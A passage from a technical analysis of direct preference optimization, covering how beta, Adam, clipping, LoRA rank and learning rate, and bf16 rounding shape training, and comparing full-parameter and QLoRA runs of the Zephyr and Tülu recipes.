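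If the weights of all pairs fall together, Adam can partly undo the resulting drop in step size. With Kingma and Ba's default settings, $\hat m$ mostly reflects the last ten steps or so and $\hat v$ the last thousand. Suppose every pair's weight dropped at once from 0.5 to 0.12 after a long stretch of steady gradients. Adam's steps would first shrink to 24% of their original size. As the older, larger squared gradients faded from $\hat v$, the steps would grow back to 38% after 1,000 steps and 74% after 3,000, even with the weight still at 0.12. A run of about a thousand steps therefore keeps much of the reduction in step size, but a much longer run may not.

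Adam's steps also shrink when gradients from successive batches have opposite signs, because they cancel in $\hat m$ but not in $\hat v$. Kingma and Ba describe this as automatic annealing near an optimum. In DPO, it could slow training at any beta once the easy pairs contribute little gradient and the gradients from the remaining pairs conflict.

Gradient clipping restores part of the effect of beta's constant factor. Clipping scales down any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold, and Ferrara and colleagues used the common threshold of 1.0. Kruzhilov logged an initial gradient length of $8.9\times10^{-5}$ at a beta of $10^{-6}$. Scaled in proportion to beta, that length would be 8.9 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.89 at 0.01. A threshold of 1.0 would therefore shrink the initial gradient about ninefold at a beta of 0.1 and leave it unchanged at 0.01.

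Adam would cancel that shrinkage too if it were the same for every batch. But clipping shrinks longer gradients more, so a batch with an unusually long gradient loses influence relative to the others. If one batch's gradient is twice as long as another's and both exceed the threshold, clipping makes them the same length. At a tenth of the beta, both might fall below the threshold and keep their two-to-one ratio.

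Clipping also delays the overall fading. If only the weight changed, the gradient in the example with a starting length of 8.9 would stay above the threshold until the weight fell to about 0.056, at a margin of 2.8. But in Kruzhilov's run, the gradient was about fifteen times longer by the last epoch than in the first, as the policy's log-probabilities became more sensitive to the adapter's weights.

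### When beta should make little difference

For small margins, the gradient weight is approximately

$$\sigma(-\beta\Delta) \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta\Delta}{4}$$

With Adam, the constant factor of beta in the DPO gradient cancels, so beta affects training only through the weight on each preference pair, $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Here $\Delta$ is the policy-to-reference log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If a run ends while $\beta\Delta$ is still small on most pairs, most of these weights remain close to one half. Two such runs that differ only in beta should therefore produce nearly the same policy.

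For example, suppose training stops when the typical gap is 2 nats. The weight is then 0.495 at a beta of 0.01 and about 10% lower, 0.45, at a beta of 0.1. The difference reaches that size only at the end of the run. The logged margins would still differ tenfold because they include beta, and the losses would be 0.683 and 0.598.

A flat result from a beta sweep can mean that the runs were too short, or the learning rate too low, for beta to matter. This is more likely when a LoRA run reuses the learning rate from full-parameter training. The range of betas also matters, because at a beta of 0.5 even a 2-nat gap lowers the weight on a pair's gradient to 0.27. With longer runs or higher learning rates, a lower beta should produce wider gaps, since each pair keeps its influence for longer. Sweeps that vary both beta and the learning rate can test this.

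Plain gradient descent leads to a different prediction, because lowering beta also slows the run. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops when the gradient with respect to the gap falls below some tolerance $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau$ and solving for the gap gives

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

This holds for betas above $2\tau$. Below that, the gradient starts under the tolerance, so the policy stays at the reference. The final gap is largest at a beta of about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks on either side. With $\tau = 6\times10^{-4}$, close to the value Kruzhilov fitted to one set of runs, the formula gives a gap of 275 nats at a beta of 0.01 and 51 nats at 0.1.

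Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by beta, which removes the constant factor without changing the minimizer. In the same model, the final gap then becomes $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\tau}{\tau}$, so a tenfold lower beta gives a tenfold wider gap. Adam also roughly cancels this factor, without a change to the loss, so this second formula is the better guide to ordinary DPO runs. However, Adam's averages shift during training, so no single tolerance describes those runs well.

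### One label per pair and the unbounded gap

In both formulas, training stops at a finite gap because the optimizer stops making progress. The loss itself has no minimum at a finite gap when each pair has one fixed label. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) made this argument against DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*.

If people always prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can match that probability of 1 only with an infinite difference in reward. DPO's ideal solution then gives the rejected response a probability of zero for any positive beta, so the penalty for leaving the reference no longer restrains the policy on that pair.

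Real preferences are rarely unanimous. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response $y_w$. If the dataset had many labels for the pair in that proportion, the best margin would be $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. Dividing by beta gives a gap of 13.9 nats at a beta of 0.1 and 139 nats at 0.01, so beta would limit how far the gap grows. With a single label, the observed preference is always 100%, so DPO trains as if everyone preferred the chosen response, and beta no longer sets a finite limit.

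The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens. Beta changes how quickly the loss curve flattens but doesn't give it a minimum. Any limit on how far training widens the gap must come from elsewhere, mainly the learning rate, the number of steps and what the trainable weights can represent.

How much this matters in practice depends on how fast the gap grows. If a given gradient always had the same effect on the gap under plain gradient descent, the time needed to reach a margin $m$ would be proportional to $m + e^m - 1$. Reaching a margin of 4 would take about seven times as long as reaching a margin of 2, and reaching 8 would take about 360 times as long as reaching 2. The gap has no upper limit, but a run of fixed length won't push it very far past the region where the weight fades. Adam weakens this slowdown to the extent that it restores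 the step size.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can limit the problem. They also explain that RLHF may suffer from it less because a separately trained reward model usually underfits. Its rewards therefore stay finite even for unanimous labels, and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO lacks this unintended regularization because it has no separate reward model.

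The argument also assumes that each pair is fitted independently. A real network uses the same weights for all pairs, so similar pairs with opposite labels act somewhat like repeated labels on one pair. If a policy could not tell ten pairs apart, and eight had one label and two the opposite, their shared gap would settle at the 13.9 nats worked out above for a beta of 0.1. A low-rank adapter can distinguish fewer pairs independently, so low rank might limit the gap in this way. It doesn't guarantee a limit, because if one direction of change improves every pair, even a rank-1 adapter can keep growing along it.

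Changing the labels restores a finite target. Conservative DPO, one of the variants Kruzhilov analyses, assumes that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong. Its gradient becomes zero at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. When $\varepsilon$ and beta are both 0.1, this margin corresponds to a gap of 22 nats, and the loss pushes any larger gap back down.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead replaced the loss with identity preference optimization (IPO), which pulls every pair towards the same finite gap:

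$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Beta now sets the target gap directly, at 5 nats for a beta of 0.1 and 50 nats for 0.01. It also has the opposite effect on the early gradient, because the derivative at a gap of zero is $-1/\beta$, which grows in magnitude as beta falls.

A uniform target also has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a uniform target strengthens the training signal on hard pairs, where the true difference in quality is small, and weakens it on easy ones. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the target may be too small to correct a pair that the reference ranks wrongly. For example, if the reference gives the rejected response 10 nats more log-probability than the chosen one, a policy that reaches IPO's target exactly at a beta of 0.1 still gives the rejected response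 5 nats more.

Papers also disagree about whether a finite gap keeps the policy near the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) says IPO's squared loss ensures this, because it discourages the ratios between responses from straying far from the reference's. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that controlling the ratio between two responses doesn't control the probability of either. The objection seems right for ordinary datasets, which cover a tiny share of possible responses. A policy could lower the log-probability of the chosen response by 95 nats and that of the rejected one by 100, and IPO's loss at a beta of 0.1 would be zero. The lost probability would go to responses outside the dataset.

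The argument implies that LoRA and full-parameter DPO runs with the same beta have no common finite gap that both should reach. If one run has drifted further after 1,000 steps, it may simply have moved faster.

### How rank, alpha and the learning rate set the size of the change

On Adam's first step, $\hat m$ is the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is its absolute value, so every weight with a non-negligible gradient moves up or down by the learning rate $\eta$. In full-parameter DPO, each entry of $W$ with such a gradient therefore changes by $\eta$.

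In LoRA only $B$ moves on the first step, and each of its entries changes by $\eta$. The resulting change to one entry of $W$ is a sum over the adapter's $r$ inner dimensions:

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\eta\sum_{k=1}^{r} \pm A_{kj}$$

Ferrara and colleagues used a rank of 32 and an alpha of 64 for their larger models. For a layer of width 4096, Hugging Face's adapter library draws the entries of $A$ uniformly from the range $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096}$, or ±0.0156, which gives a standard deviation of 0.0090. If the signs in the sum were random, 32 such terms would add up to about $\sqrt{32}\times 0.0090$, or 0.051. Multiplying by $\alpha/r$, which is 2, gives 0.10, so each weight would move by about a tenth of the full-parameter step at the same learning rate.

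This estimate matches the tenfold ratio between the best learning rates for the two methods, but partly by luck. The general formula for width $n$ and rank $r$ is $\alpha/\sqrt{3nr}$. With alpha held at 64, it gives 0.20 at rank 8 and 0.05 at rank 128, which implies a fourfold change in the learning rate. But Thinking Machines found that, with alpha fixed, the best rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

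The main weakness of the estimate is that the size of a weight change is a poor measure of its effect. Suppose the gradient comes from a single token whose 4096 input values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In the full-parameter step, all 4096 changes in a row of $W$ add up to shift the output by about $3{,}270\,\eta$. The LoRA step acts on the input only through 32 random combinations of its values and shifts the output by about $29\,\eta$. The ratio of the LoRA shift to the full-parameter shift is closer to a hundredth than a tenth. A real batch contains many tokens with different gradients, so its ratio would also differ from this one.

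Each entry of $B$ moves in the direction that reduces the loss, so the signs in the sum are not really random either. Thinking Machines used this to explain why the best learning rate barely depends on rank. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ pieces, each from one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. All the pieces start from the same random distribution, so the expected first update is the same for each. Dividing by $r$ turns the sum into an average, whose expected value doesn't change as more pieces are added. The useful part of the change therefore stays the same size as the rank rises, while the random parts shrink.

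After the first step, $A$ also changes. Thinking Machines showed that, with Adam and a negligible $\epsilon$, two combinations of settings determine how a LoRA run behaves. The first is alpha times the starting scale of $A$ times $B$'s learning rate, which sets the size of the first updates to the model. The second is the starting scale of $A$ divided by $A$'s learning rate, which sets how many steps it takes to change $A$ substantially. Doubling alpha therefore doubles the size of the first updates. Doubling the learning rate, which $A$ and $B$ usually share, does the same and also makes $A$ change twice as fast.

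At the DPO learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, an entry of $A$ would need about 1,800 steps in the same direction to move by its typical starting size, and Ferrara and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps. Thousands of small, coordinated changes across its entries can still alter what $A$ does to a particular input much sooner, so it would be wrong to treat $A$ as fixed.

### The best learning rate at different ranks

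Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, developed a theory that accounts for how both matrices change during training. They asked what learning rate keeps the adapter's effect on its layer's output from vanishing or exploding as the model's width $n$ and the rank $r$ grow together. They made the problem tractable by replacing Adam with an optimizer that moves each weight by exactly the learning rate, training one layer on one example, and holding the number of steps fixed.

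When $A$ starts random and $B$ at zero, they found that the change in the layer's output at each step scales as the larger of two terms:

$$\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\eta\, r \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\eta^2\, r\, n$$

The left-hand term comes from changes in $B$ while $A$ keeps its random starting values. The right-hand term comes from the accumulated changes in $A$, which align with the input across all $n$ dimensions and then pass through $B$. Keeping the larger term at a constant size determines the learning rate, which depends on how alpha changes with rank.

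| Starting values | Multiplier $\alpha/r$ | Predicted best learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ random, $B$ zero | constant, so alpha rises with rank | proportional to $1/\sqrt{nr}$ |
| $A$ random, $B$ zero | $1/\sqrt{r}$ | proportional to $1/(\sqrt{n}\,r^{1/4})$ |
| $A$ random, $B$ zero | $1/r$, so alpha is constant | proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| $B$ random, $A$ zero | 1 | proportional to $1/n$ |
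| Full-parameter training | none | proportional to $1/n$ |

Setting alpha to twice the rank, as is common, keeps the multiplier at 2. Going from rank 16 to rank 64 should then halve the best learning rate, for example from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $2.5\times10^{-6}$. With alpha fixed at 32, the best learning rate should stay the same. Raising rank and alpha together at one learning rate therefore also makes the updates larger, so a difference between runs might have little to do with the adapter's capacity.

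Chen and colleagues tested the rules with learning-rate sweeps on language models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, a text classifier, an image classifier and a vision-language model, all under supervised training. They also tried reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned an image generator. The best learning rate mostly fell as rank increased when the multiplier was constant, and stayed within about a factor of two when the multiplier was $1/r$. They didn't test DPO. Its loss changes the gradients as the gap grows, but its early steps don't obviously differ from those in the cases they studied.

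The theory also predicts that an adapter's best learning rate should carry over to full-parameter training if $B$ starts random, $A$ starts at zero and the multiplier is 1. With this setup, the best rate scales with width in the same way as for full-parameter training and doesn't depend on rank. In the experiments, the best rates for the two methods nearly coincided for most models, but the text classifier's best rate was slightly lower with full-parameter training. Tuning the learning rate on an adapter could take much less memory, because full-parameter training of the 8-billion-parameter model took more than twice as much memory as training a rank-256 adapter.

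Such an adapter would also work with the usual DPO reference, because $BA$ is still zero at the start. However, Chen and colleagues note that matching scaling is only a necessary condition for the rates to transfer. Two rates can depend on width in the same way and still differ by a constant factor.

For the standard adapter with $A$ random and alpha fixed, the theory predicts that the ratio of the LoRA learning rate to the full-parameter learning rate should grow as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the model's width, so it should double between a width of 1024 and one of 4096. The tenfold rule is then a reasonable average over the models people have tested, and it could be off by a factor of about two for much narrower or wider models.

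### Updates too small for 16-bit weights

Full-parameter DPO uses very low learning rates, and at $5\times10^{-7}$ whether the weights change at all can depend on their number format. Many models store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers depends on their size, and is about 0.00012 near 0.02, a typical size for a weight.

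Adam's update at this learning rate is at most about 0.0000005. Adding it to a bf16 weight of 0.02 gives a result much closer to the old value than to the next value bf16 can represent, so the result is rounded back to the old value. The same thing happens at each later update, so the weight stays unchanged even after a thousand updates in one direction, which without rounding would together move it by 0.0005, or about four bf16 steps.

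Representable values are closer together near zero, so an update of $5\times10^{-7}$ can change only weights below about 0.00024 in magnitude. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, only about 1% are that small. The rest would stay fixed even though the optimizer had computed updates for them.

The standard solution is to keep a 32-bit (fp32) copy of the weights, called master weights, and apply the updates to that copy. Near 0.02, the spacing between fp32 values is about $2\times10^{-9}$, so an update of $5\times10^{-7}$ is more than 250 times the spacing. For this reason, Ferrara and colleagues kept fp32 master weights in their full-parameter runs, though they did most of the calculation in bf16. Dropping the copy is tempting because it would reduce the earlier memory estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model from 112 GB to 84 GB.

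LoRA avoids the problem because it never adds its updates to the frozen weights during training. For their larger models, Ferrara and colleagues used fp32 adapters on a bf16 base with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$. The small changes accumulate in $B$ and $A$, and the layer adds the adapter's output to the frozen matrix's output. 16-bit arithmetic may round that sum, but the rounding doesn't change the adapter's stored weights.

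The protection comes from the fp32 format, not the low rank. With bf16 adapters at the same learning rate, $B$ would learn at first because it starts at zero, where bf16 values are very closely spaced, but most entries of $A$ would not change. An update of $5\times10^{-6}$ can move only entries with magnitude below about 0.002, and in a model of width 4096 about seven in eight entries of $A$ start above that.

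Merging the adapter into bf16 weights after training can introduce rounding again. A total change of 0.00005 to a weight of 0.02 is less than half the spacing between adjacent bf16 values there, so the merge would discard it. A fair evaluation of a LoRA run should therefore keep the adapter separate or check that merging hasn't changed the results. Anyone reporting that LoRA matched or beat full-parameter DPO should also state whether the full-parameter run had fp32 master weights, since without them most of its weights may never have changed.

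## The Zephyr recipe in full-parameter and QLoRA form

Zephyr is a 7-billion-parameter chat model that a team at Hugging Face released in 2023. In *ZEPHYR*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) updated every weight in all their DPO runs. They wrote that they had not tried LoRA or similar methods but expected similar results from them. The paper therefore did not compare adapters with full-parameter training, although people often cite Zephyr as evidence that adapters do worse in DPO.

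The comparison comes from the Alignment Handbook, Hugging Face's public collection of training recipes. Its developers used a revised version of the Zephyr recipe to train one model by full-parameter DPO and another by QLoRA, then released both with their training logs. The logs show that the full-parameter policy widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses more than the QLoRA policy did, but not that it became a better chat model.

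### The original run

Tunstall and colleagues ran SFT on Mistral 7B, a pretrained model, using about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which GPT-4 had rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one. They picked the rejected response at random from the other three, because always taking the worst would have made the pairs less varied and too easy.

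Zephyr-7b-beta was trained with DPO for three epochs at a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, and it scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. (The "beta" in its name is a version label, not the DPO coefficient.) In a separate ablation, SFT alone scored 6.64, and SFT followed by one epoch of DPO scored 7.00. Running DPO directly on Mistral 7B, without SFT, scored 4.76, partly because the model did not learn the chat format well.

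After the first epoch, the policy had largely memorised its training pairs. In the log Hugging Face published with *zephyr-7b-beta*, the training loss drops from about 0.50 to 0.09 at the start of the second epoch and finishes near 0.005. The loss on held-out pairs reached its minimum of 0.50 about a fifth of the way through the first epoch, then finished at 0.75, higher than the 0.693 of a policy before any DPO training. Yet Tunstall and colleagues got their best MT-Bench score from this three-epoch model. Held-out DPO loss therefore predicted chat quality poorly in this recipe, but it is one of the few numbers available for both of the later checkpoints.

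### The change to one epoch at beta 0.01

After the release, the data company Argilla found a few thousand wrong preference labels in UltraFeedback, and a bug in TRL's learning-rate scheduler turned out to have ended SFT early. The Handbook's developers corrected for both problems and searched for new settings. In their *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β* on GitHub, they report that one epoch at a beta of 0.01 was enough to match the original model's performance, which had taken three epochs at 0.1.

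This result is useful in practice but is a weak test of beta, because the labels, SFT model, number of epochs and batch size changed too. The instructions also give no scores for the two settings, so it is hard to know how close the "comparable" results were.

*Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024) offers some independent support. It applies the Zephyr recipe to a smaller model and reports more stable training and a better final model after lowering beta to 0.01, but it also changed the learning rate, to $4\times10^{-6}$. The report calls this a reduction, which is puzzling because the Zephyr paper used a rate eight times lower. The Tülu 2 models, by contrast, were trained with the original Zephyr settings.

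The table compares the original run with the Handbook's two versions. The step counts are estimates from the logs.

| Setting | Original Zephyr | Handbook, full-parameter | Handbook, QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT start | Full-parameter SFT, one epoch | zephyr-7b-sft-full | zephyr-7b-sft-qlora |
| Learning rate | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| Schedule | Linear | Cosine | Cosine |
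| Beta | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 128 | 64 |
| Optimizer steps | about 5,800 | about 480 | about 960 |
| Rank and alpha | none | none | not on the model card |

The missing rank makes it hard to learn about adapter capacity from this pair. A user's configuration file, *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora / adapter_config.json*, sets rank and alpha to 128 and places adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. That adapter has the same name as the Handbook's but was made for a different model, with 3 billion parameters, so it is only weak evidence of what the Handbook used. If the Handbook's run did use rank 128 on all those matrices, it trained about 336 million weights, or 4.6% of Mistral 7B. We could infer little about adapters of rank 8 or 16 from a result at that size.

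### Recovering beta and the gap from the logs

The model cards don't list beta either, but you can calculate it from two rows of a log. A logged reward is beta times the difference between a response's log-probability under the trained model and under the fixed reference model. Subtracting one row from the other cancels the reference term, so beta is the change in reward divided by the change in log-probability.

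In the log of Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, the average reward of the rejected responses went from 0.0120 at step 100 to −0.5020 at step 200. Their average log-probability went from −250.5929 to −301.9975. Therefore

$$\beta = \frac{-0.5020-0.0120}{-301.9975+250.5929} = \frac{-0.5140}{-51.4046} \approx 0.0100$$

The same two rows for Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* give $-0.8720/-87.1968$, which is also 0.0100. A forum post about a Hugging Face workshop, *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook*, quotes QLoRA settings with the same beta, 0.01. In eengad's forum thread *Question*, another user points to this value in the Handbook's full-parameter configuration.

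At this beta, the QLoRA model card's final reward margin of 0.6641 corresponds to a log-ratio gap of 66 nats. DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen responses, which have a reward of −0.8609, by 86 nats and that of the rejected responses by 153 nats.

| Final value on held-out pairs | Original Zephyr | Handbook, full-parameter | Handbook, QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.7496 | 0.5042 | 0.5473 |
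| Accuracy | 0.7812 | 0.7539 | 0.7422 |
| Reward margin | 3.7963 | 0.9980 | 0.6641 |
| Log-ratio gap | 38 nats | 100 nats | 66 nats |
| Change in chosen log-probability | −45 nats | −105 nats | −86 nats |
| Change in rejected log-probability | −83 nats | −205 nats | −153 nats |

The original Zephyr moved least in nats, even though its reward margin was the largest, at 3.80 compared with 1.00 and 0.66 for the other two runs. Its gap stayed near 15 nats from step 400 to the end of the first epoch, whereas the Handbook's full-parameter run had passed 45 nats by step 100 at the same peak learning rate. This difference is roughly expected because beta changes where training slows, although the larger batches and corrected labels may also have contributed.

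The original model had a gap of 38 nats and the Handbook's full-parameter model had a gap of 100, yet the Handbook's developers judged the two models comparable in performance. If a difference that large had no obvious effect on quality, the smaller difference between 66 and 100 nats is no reason to think that the QLoRA model is worse.

The difference in accuracy is even less meaningful. Every accuracy in the two Handbook logs is a multiple of 1/256, to within rounding, which suggests that the logged averages cover only 256 pairs. If so, the full-parameter policy ranked 193 pairs correctly and the QLoRA policy 190, and the standard error of each accuracy is about 2.7 percentage points, more than twice the difference between them.

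The loss difference of 0.043 mostly reflects the difference in gap. Of two policies that rank pairs equally well at a beta of 0.01, the one with wider gaps will usually have a lower loss, until the gaps on the pairs it ranks wrongly grow too large.

### Why the QLoRA run stopped at a smaller gap

Besides the method, the two runs differ in their SFT model, learning rate, batch size and number of steps. The SFT models gave noticeably different log-probabilities to the held-out responses before DPO began. Subtracting the change during DPO from the final log-probability gives a starting value for the chosen responses of −263 nats under the full-parameter SFT model and −250 under the QLoRA one. For the rejected responses, the starting values were −263 and −252, so the two runs' gaps aren't strictly comparable.

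The learning rate probably matters more. QLoRA had ten times the rate, in line with the usual rule, but still progressed more slowly:

| Step | Gap, full-parameter | Gap, QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47 nats | 3 nats |
| 200 | 84 nats | 27 nats |
| 300 | 89 nats | 41 nats |
| 400 | 102 nats | 48 nats |

Part of the early difference comes from the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero. The warm-up lasted about 48 steps in the full-parameter run and 96 in the QLoRA run. Each full-parameter step also averaged over twice as many pairs as a QLoRA step. At step 400, long after both warm-ups had ended, the full-parameter gap was still twice as wide as the QLoRA gap.

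The QLoRA gap then levelled off, rising only from 65 nats at step 700 to 66 at the end. The cosine schedule was reducing the learning rate to zero over the same steps, which would make any run level off, so the plateau does not show that the adapter had run out of capacity.

Public reruns of the recipe help separate the two explanations. One Hugging Face user started from the same QLoRA SFT model and kept the learning rate and beta, but used a batch size of 16. Another, daijiao, started from the full-parameter SFT model and used a batch size of 4. Both trained for one epoch, so the smaller batches meant many more steps.

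| Run | SFT start | Batch size | Steps | Loss | Margin | Gap | Change in chosen log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook, full-parameter | Full | 128 | about 480 | 0.5042 | 0.9980 | 100 nats | −105 nats |
| Handbook, QLoRA | QLoRA | 64 | about 960 | 0.5473 | 0.6641 | 66 nats | −86 nats |
| QLoRA rerun | QLoRA | 16 | about 3,800 | 0.4863 | 1.0979 | 110 nats | −281 nats |
| QLoRA rerun (daijiao) | Full | 4 | about 15,300 | 0.5299 | 1.5772 | 158 nats | −307 nats |

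With four times as many steps, QLoRA exceeded the full-parameter model's gap and reached a lower loss. The Handbook's QLoRA run therefore probably stopped at 66 nats because it took too few steps for its learning rate, not because an adapter on 4-bit weights couldn't go further. However, the user's card doesn't list the adapter's rank, which could have been higher than the Handbook's.

At step 900, the batch-16 rerun had a gap of 65 nats, almost the same as the Handbook's QLoRA run, although it had trained on only a quarter as many pairs. The match is partly luck, since the rerun's learning rate was still near its peak and the Handbook run's had almost reached zero. Still, it fits the idea that the gap depended more on the number of updates than on the amount of data.

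More steps did not always help. In daijiao's run, the held-out loss reached its low of 0.5088 a little over halfway through, then rose to 0.5299 while the gap continued to trend upward. Wider gaps raise the average loss when the model ranks some pairs incorrectly, because the loss grows almost in proportion to the size of a mistake. This is the only one of these adapter runs to share its SFT model with the Handbook's full-parameter run, but it took about 32 times as many steps, so it's hardly a controlled comparison.

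Full-parameter reruns varied much less. One Hugging Face user changed the random seed and got a margin of 0.9430, and another rerun on Hugging Face ended at 0.9573. A third, by the user statking, started from a separately trained SFT model and reached about 0.82. At a beta of 0.01, these margins are gaps of 94, 96 and 82 nats. Random seeds alone are therefore unlikely to explain the 34-nat difference between the Handbook's two checkpoints, but changing the batch size in the QLoRA runs produced a considerably larger difference.

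### The fall in the chosen responses' probability

The reruns also show that the batch-16 QLoRA policy moved much further from its reference on the chosen responses than the full-parameter model did to reach nearly the same gap. At step 2,000, the QLoRA policy had a gap of 99.9 nats, and its chosen responses had lost 239 nats. The finished full-parameter model had a gap of 99.8 nats, and its chosen responses had lost 105.

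The Handbook's own pair of models shows the same tendency, but less strongly. At a gap of 66, the chosen responses had lost 86 nats under the QLoRA model and about 68 under the full-parameter model. The full-parameter figure is interpolated between rows of that model's log.

This may not be a property of adapters, although a low-rank change might make it harder to lower one response's probability without also lowering that of a similar one. In the batch-16 run, the chosen responses' log-probability had fallen by 157 nats at step 500 but by only 78 at step 600, while the gap between chosen and rejected responses barely moved, from 48 to 50. Shifts shared by both responses don't affect the DPO loss, so they can vary widely from one checkpoint to the next, and small batches and a higher learning rate would make them vary more.

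Number formats may have affected the full-parameter model too. Hugging Face lists its weights as bf16. The learning rate summed over the whole run is about 0.00012, which is roughly the most that Adam would normally move a weight, and about one bf16 step for a weight near 0.02. Rounding must therefore have discarded many of the smaller changes in the released file. The model still clearly learned something, since the gaps recorded in its training log were around 100 nats by the end.

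### Chat and capability scores

Neither Handbook checkpoint appears to have published MT-Bench or AlpacaEval scores. The MT-Bench score of 7.34 that people quote for Zephyr is from the original model, which was trained with a different beta, different data and a different number of epochs.

Scores from a single MT-Bench run would be weak evidence of a difference between models unless they were far apart. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) tested the original model again and got 7.02, which differs from the earlier score by 0.32. That is nearly as large as the 0.36 gain from one epoch of DPO in the Zephyr paper's ablation. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the Zephyr paper, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF progress* that people often regard differences of the size seen between the paper's one-, two- and three-epoch models as noise.

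*Adding Evaluation Results*, posted by the automated account leaderboard-pr-bot, gives the QLoRA model's scores on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The same account posted scores for the QLoRA SFT model and the full-parameter SFT model. The leaderboard includes MMLU, GSM8K and tests of school science (ARC), everyday inference (HellaSwag and Winogrande) and resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

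| Test | Full-parameter SFT | QLoRA SFT | QLoRA SFT, then QLoRA DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 57.68 | 60.07 | 63.65 |
| HellaSwag | 80.82 | 82.36 | 85.35 |
| MMLU | 60.31 | 61.65 | 63.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 41.71 | 38.88 | 47.14 |
| Winogrande | 76.09 | 76.80 | 79.01 |
| GSM8K | 28.73 | 34.27 | 42.08 |
| Average | 57.56 | 59.00 | 63.51 |

QLoRA DPO raised every score, with the largest gains on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. By this measure the model lost no ability, even though it now assigned much lower probability to the responses in the preference data. The table has no matching column for full-parameter DPO, so it can't be used to tell whether QLoRA preserved more ability than full-parameter training.

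If that column existed, the difference between the SFT models would make it harder to interpret. Mistral 7B scored 37.83 on GSM8K before this training. Full-parameter SFT lowered the score by 9 points and QLoRA SFT by less than 4. The two DPO runs therefore started more than 5 points apart on GSM8K, and SFT alone could account for a difference of that size between the final models.

The original Zephyr model's leaderboard scores are the nearest substitute, but its training differed too much from the QLoRA model's to attribute the differences in their scores to the choice between an adapter and full-parameter DPO. The original model had three epochs of DPO on data with known label errors, after a software bug had cut its SFT run short. Hugging Face lists its GSM8K score as 12.74, about 29 points below the QLoRA model's, but this gap doesn't establish that full-parameter DPO caused severe forgetting.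 On TruthfulQA, it scored 57.45, about 10 points above the QLoRA model.

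## What the Tülu recipes did and did not compare

Tülu 2 is a family of chat models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released in 2023. In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that QLoRA did clearly worse than full-parameter training in SFT, so they never tried it for DPO. People nevertheless often cite Tülu 2, like Zephyr, as evidence that adapters do worse than full-parameter training in DPO.

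### The QLoRA comparison in SFT

Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models of three sizes on 326,154 instruction examples, once by updating every weight and once with QLoRA. None of the models in this comparison had any DPO training.

| Size | SFT method | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU | TydiQA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Full-parameter | 73.9 | 34.0 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 53.0 |
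| 7B | QLoRA | 56.1 | 20.5 | 48.8 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
| 13B | Full-parameter | 78.9 | 46.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 60.8 |
| 13B | QLoRA | 65.6 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| 70B | Full-parameter | 86.6 | 73.0 | 67.3 | 53.6 | 73.4 |
| 70B | QLoRA | 78.6 | 64.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 71.0 |

AlpacaEval used GPT-4 as the judge and answers from Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline. TydiQA pairs questions in many languages with passages that contain the answers.

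QLoRA trailed full-parameter SFT on AlpacaEval by 17.8 points at 7B, 13.3 at 13B and 8.0 at 70B. Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, since two models that both win most comparisons have less room to differ. The odds of winning were 2.2 times as high with full-parameter SFT as with QLoRA at 7B and 1.8 times as high at 70B, a smaller narrowing than in points.

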